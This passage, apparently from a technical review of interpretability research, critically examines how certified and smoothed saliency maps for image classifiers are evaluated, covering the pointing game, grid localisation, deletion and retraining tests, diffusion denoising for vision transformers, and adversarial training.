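Both voting methods rank the gradients in each noisy copy before averaging, so their maps are not the gradient of the noise-averaged score. For example, multiplying the class score by ten would multiply its gradient by ten but leave every vote unchanged.

Taking absolute values before ranking sometimes describes the original network better than averaging signed derivatives does. Consider the score 5|x − 0.5| + y at x = 0.5. The derivative with respect to x is 5 in half of the noisy copies and −5 in the other half, so its signed average is 0, while the average for y is 1. A signed map would highlight y and leave x dark, even though moving x by 0.1 in either direction raises the score by 0.5 and raising y by 0.1 adds only 0.1. Methods that take absolute values before ranking put x first in every copy.

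Voting can also hide an important pixel. In the earlier table of five noisy copies, pixel Z had gradients of 90, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If those five copies were typical, the noise-averaged score would be more sensitive to Z than to any other pixel, yet both kinds of vote ranked Z last. Ignoring the gradient of 90 is sensible if it comes from a noisy pattern that no camera would produce, but if it marks a threshold that ordinary photographs also cross, the certified map leaves out the most important pixel.

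A vote therefore measures how often a pixel ranks highly across inputs near the image. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but it differs from how strongly the pixel affects the score, and readers can't tell from a heat map which of the two it shows.

### Pointing at the labelled object

Liu and colleagues report that Rényi-Robust-Smooth is both more accurate and more robust than Sparsified SmoothGrad. They found this surprising because people usually expect robustness to reduce accuracy.

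Liu and colleagues measure accuracy with a pointing game. In the standard version, a map scores +1 for an object if the map's top pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object, and −1 otherwise. The score is averaged over all objects. Liu and colleagues extend the game by using the share of the top k pixels that falls inside the box. If 1,800 of the top 2,500 pixels are inside, the share is 72%.

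The network plays no part in deciding the right answer. If the box fills 60% of a photograph, about 60% of pixels chosen at random will fall inside it. A program that always highlights the centre probably does better, because photographers tend to put their subject there. If a network recognised gazelles by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score poorly.

The pointing game therefore tests plausibility. Its result is still useful to someone who wants to find the object, and it suggests that graded votes do not scatter the highlights. But it is not evidence that the maps became robust without losing faithfulness.

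### Four photographs in a grid

Anani and colleagues use a localisation test whose score depends more on the network. They put four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and compute a map for one class. The score is the share of the highlighted area that falls in the matching photograph, and chance is 25%. An edge detector would score at about chance, because all four photographs have edges. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, mostly highlighted edges regardless of the class.

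The test still assumes that the evidence for a class lies in its own photograph. This is reasonable, but a network might also use the absence of something elsewhere in the grid as evidence.

The certified version of the score counts only pixels certified as "important". Anani and colleagues tested certified radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22, which correspond to noise levels of about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.33. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

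| Method | Map at the input | Map at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Near perfect for the top 10% of pixels, and least affected by noise | Good |
| Occlusion | Similar to RISE | Good |
| LRP | Best combination of certified and ordinary scores | Good |
| Plain gradient | Highest of the backpropagation methods at σ = 0.15 | Chance |
| Guided backpropagation | Lowest of the backpropagation methods at σ = 0.15 | Chance |
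| CAM, Grad-CAM | Below chance | Near perfect for the top 10% of pixels |
| Other CAM variants | Below chance | Below chance as noise increases |

Anani and colleagues also found that, for most methods at the input, certified scores were higher than ordinary scores for the original maps. They suggest that certification removes false highlights outside the correct photograph, which would mean that smoothing improves the map.

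However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the ordinary score weights each pixel by its value, while the certified score counts pixels equally and leaves out undecided ones. Suppose a map marks half of the grid's 200,704 pixels as important, and 35% of those are in the right photograph. If only 500 of the marked pixels are certified and 400 of them are in the right photograph, the score rises to 80%, even though more than 99% of the marked pixels have been left out. Similarly, the plain gradient at the input had a high localisation score but almost no certified pixels.

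Requiring more agreement between copies has a similar effect. Raising the threshold τ from 0.60 to 0.75 improved localisation for nearly all methods and reduced the number of certified pixels for most of them.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In deletion tests, Anani and colleagues set the certified important pixels to zero, starting with the most important, and recorded the network's confidence in the original class after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly.

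For maps at the input, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drops and Grad-CAM the smallest. For maps at the last layer, most methods changed the prediction after the first step, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, whose maps at this layer are nearly constant grids that fail the localisation test. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid pattern creates an artefact that disrupts the network's prediction. So a steep drop can mean that the map highlighted the evidence or that the deletion damaged the picture in an unusual way.

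Another problem is that the methods delete different numbers of pixels. Each method deletes only the pixels it has certified as important, so one with few certificates removes little of the image and causes a small drop, even if its choices are excellent. The test result therefore depends on both faithfulness and robustness.

Anani and colleagues also compared certified maps only with each other. They did not measure how much smoothing reduces faithfulness, which would require deleting equal numbers of pixels according to the base map and the smoothed map of the same network, and comparing the results at several noise levels.

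### Retraining after deletion

Retraining is an older way to deal with deletion artefacts. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with the same kind of gaps, a drop in accuracy shows that the missing pixels carried useful information.

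Most popular maps did no better than a random choice of pixels. Averaging plain gradients over noisy copies did no better than a single map, but averaging squared gradients did much better than random choice. Quadratic SmoothGrad uses the same idea of averaging squared gradients, and Levine and colleagues could certify almost no overlap for it. A method can therefore do well in this test without having a good certificate.

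Retraining has its own weakness, because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose either the ears or the tail is enough to identify a dog, and the original network uses only the ears. A faithful map highlights the ears, but a network retrained on images without them learns to use the tail. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score.

### Light and heavy smoothing

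Jin and colleagues study in their experiments the kind of smoothing that MuS uses, which hides features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Each feature stays visible with probability λ, so a lower λ means heavier smoothing, and λ = 1 leaves the classifier unchanged.

They explain its effect by splitting the classifier's score into contributions from groups of features. A group contributes only if all of its features are visible. With two features, for example, the score might have one part for each feature and an extra part for the pair. A group of m features stays completely visible with probability λ^m, so smoothing multiplies its contribution by λ^m:

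| Features needed together | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when two wheels and a frame are all visible. At λ = 0.5, this joint evidence loses three-quarters of its weight relative to a feature that works alone, and at λ = 0.25 it loses about 94%. Heavy smoothing changes what the classifier relies on, so an explanation of the smoothed classifier may be of little use for understanding the original.

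Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing also improves a lower bound on the stability rate. The gap between the bound and 100% is multiplied by λ, so a bound of 60% rises to 80% at λ = 0.5. But the theorem holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, and smoothing can reduce that distance. If every feature contributes separately and a blank input is exactly on the boundary, smoothing multiplies every difference between scores by λ. No prediction changes, so the stability rate stays the same.

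In the tests, light smoothing with λ of at least 0.5 generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy. Stability improved most noticeably for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. At λ = 0.25, a common setting for worst-case certificates, accuracy fell significantly. It fell more gradually for the transformers, probably because they are already trained with parts of the input hidden.

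To keep the loss of faithfulness small through light smoothing, the defender must give up nearly all of the worst-case guarantee and accept a claim about typical additions instead. At λ = 0.5, the worst-case certificate covers at most one additional feature, and for any higher λ it covers none. Gaussian certificates have a similar limit because their radius is proportional to σ.

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy and the stability of predictions, and they tested light smoothing with randomly chosen features as the explanation. The results therefore support lighter smoothing of classifiers but do not show how much noise makes a saliency map unfaithful.

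### Removing the noise before explaining

The main reply to these worries is that much of the loss in faithfulness comes from the noise itself. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its gradients on noisy copies may describe behaviour that does not occur in normal use. For example, if it misclassifies most noisy copies of a cat photograph, the averaged "cat" map comes largely from images that the network does not classify as a cat.

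Training on noisy images would help, but it changes the network. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) leave the network unchanged and remove the noise from the images instead. They explain a vision transformer by its attention weight on each image patch, and warn that noise alone can change these weights enough to make the explanation misleading.

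Their method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. The method has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion process with the same amount of noise, and rescale the noisy image to match.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
4. Feed the cleaned image to the transformer and read off the attention weights and the prediction.

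The method repeats this many times with fresh noise. The rescaling in step 2 is necessary because a diffusion model fades the image while it adds noise. At a given stage, the model's input should be √a times the image plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a falls from 1 towards 0. Dividing by √a gives the original image plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a, so the right stage is the one where this variance equals σ². For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8.

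The guarantee still holds because the diffusion model receives only the noisy image, which makes denoising a form of post-processing. The bound remains αL²/(2σ²) even if the model denoises inaccurately or adds randomness. It would fail if the model also received the clean image.

### What a denoiser can hide

The single ReLU unit shows why denoising can help. Suppose typical inputs are close to 0.9, and the denoiser moves every noisy value nine-tenths of the way to 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the denoised copies of x = 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 2.3% of them are above the threshold of 1. The averaged derivative is then 0.023 instead of 0.42, much closer to the true value of 0. If an attacker raises x to 1.0, the averaged derivative rises from 0.023 to 0.036 with the denoiser, and from 0.42 to 0.50 without it.

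At an unusual input, x = 1.5, the true derivative is 1. The denoiser moves the noisy copies to around 0.96, and only 21% end up above the threshold, so the averaged derivative is 0.21, compared with 0.84 for plain smoothing. Denoising makes the map less faithful here because the denoiser treats the unusual input as noise. In a photograph of a skin lesion, an unusual detail may be what the doctor needs to see, and a denoiser trained on everyday photographs could replace it with something more common.

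The map also leaves out the denoiser's effect. In this example, the denoiser shrinks every change in x tenfold, so the complete system is one-tenth as sensitive to x as the averaged derivative indicates. Computing the system's exact gradient would require backpropagating through the denoiser as well as the network.

### A definition of "faithful" that tests stability

Hu and colleagues call a vision transformer faithful if it meets two conditions for every change of size up to R. At least a share β of the top k patches must stay in the top k, and the distribution of predictions must change by no more than a set limit. They add the second condition because a stable ranking does not ensure a stable prediction. Attention vectors such as (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2) rank the patches in the same order but may lead to quite different predictions.

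Neither condition requires that the highlighted patches caused the prediction. Hu and colleagues divide faithfulness into stability and completeness, where completeness means that the explanation covers everything relevant to the prediction. They hold that self-attention is already complete, so they prove only stability. If self-attention is not complete, their proof does not make up for the gap. A transformer with constant attention weights and a constant prediction would count as perfectly faithful.

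Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, likewise object that the definition seems to emphasise stability alone. They examined two of the theorems and could not verify either as published. One states that the label cannot change if the divergence is at most a certain limit. Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample, and their corrected version requires the divergence to be strictly below the limit. The proof of the other relies on "utility robustness", a term Hu and colleagues do not define.

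### Tests of the denoising method

Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of vision transformer on three datasets. They report that their method resisted attacks better than the alternatives and kept the attention maps informative. Kurek and colleagues repeated part of this work, and their results matched with minor discrepancies.

One of the repeated tests used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Kurek and colleagues attacked each photograph and measured how well the heat map matched the outline. Like the pointing game, this test measures plausibility.

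The other was a deletion test on 4,000 photographs, with and without an attack. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting once with the most important and once with the least important. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are masked first and slowly when the least important are. This is better evidence of faithfulness, although masking again produces images unlike the training data.

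Neither test comes close to meeting the conditions of a certificate. The noise level σ was 8/255, and the attacker could change each value by the same amount. For a 224×224 colour image, this attack can reach an ℓ2 size of 388σ, which allows a Rényi divergence of more than 75,000 nats. Kurek and colleagues also used only two noisy copies per image, whereas Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 repetitions as an example. Any robustness in these tests is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

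The computation required is a serious obstacle to using more copies. Kurek and colleagues ran 45 denoising steps per copy, so 100,000 copies would require 4.5 million passes through the diffusion model for one photograph. Even with two copies, they found that the method had a significantly higher environmental impact than the others they tested.

### Changing the network instead of the map

A developer can also train the network so that its plain gradient map is more stable. The map is then still the exact gradient of the network in use, but the training may make the network's predictions less accurate.

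Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause misclassification. They motivate this with a model of one unit, H(w·x), whose gradient map changes by at most

(largest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

So less curvature means a more stable map. But the argument is about a single unit, where no attack can change the pixel ranking, so it covers little of what happens in a real classifier. The bound also has no finite value for a ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero.

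Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the intermediate feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original feature map. It needs only one copy of the image because it blurs across neighbouring positions inside the network. The method has no certificate.

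They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block on FMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The faithfulness test, ROAD, deletes pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings to limit artefacts. The output-stability measure compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores, and lower values are better. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps.

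| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Faithfulness (ROAD) | Output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.22 | 11.03 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.21 | 13.12 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.23 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.20 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.23 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.24 | 2.54 |
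| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.19 | 2.77 |

The faithfulness scores stayed about the same or improved, but accuracy fell by about ten points on the first two datasets and by 25 to 30 points on ImageNette. The ImageNette loss is surprisingly large, since the training attack could change each value by only 1/255. The attack's step size was twice that limit, which may have made the training worse than necessary.

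For integrated gradients, the smoothing block slightly lowered the faithfulness score on two of the three datasets compared with adversarial training alone. These scores are hard to compare between networks, though. Adversarial training concentrates the maps on fewer pixels. If the network also relies on fewer pixels, deleting them does more damage, so the score can rise even if the map describes the network no better.

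Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to test images and found that adversarial training made the maps more stable, and that the smoothing block made them more stable still. Adversarial training worsened output stability, which is measured as the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. The block recovered part of the loss, but the reported values remain worse than with ordinary training. This ratio can rise even when a map becomes steadier, because adversarial training also steadies the class scores. If the map changes half as much as before and the scores change a quarter as much, the ratio doubles.

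They also showed maps for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the smoothing block. In a direct comparison, 58% found the maps from the smoothed networks easiest to understand, and some said these maps matched the object better. The students trusted the ordinary networks least even though those were the most accurate, which is a strong reason not to treat a convincing map as a sign of a reliable prediction.

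A defender can retrain the network and still certify its smoothed map, because the Gaussian proof holds for any network. If retraining makes the gradients vary less around an image, the maps of the noisy copies are more alike, and the smoothed map stays closer to the base map. Smoothing then reduces faithfulness less, but the retrained network is less accurate.
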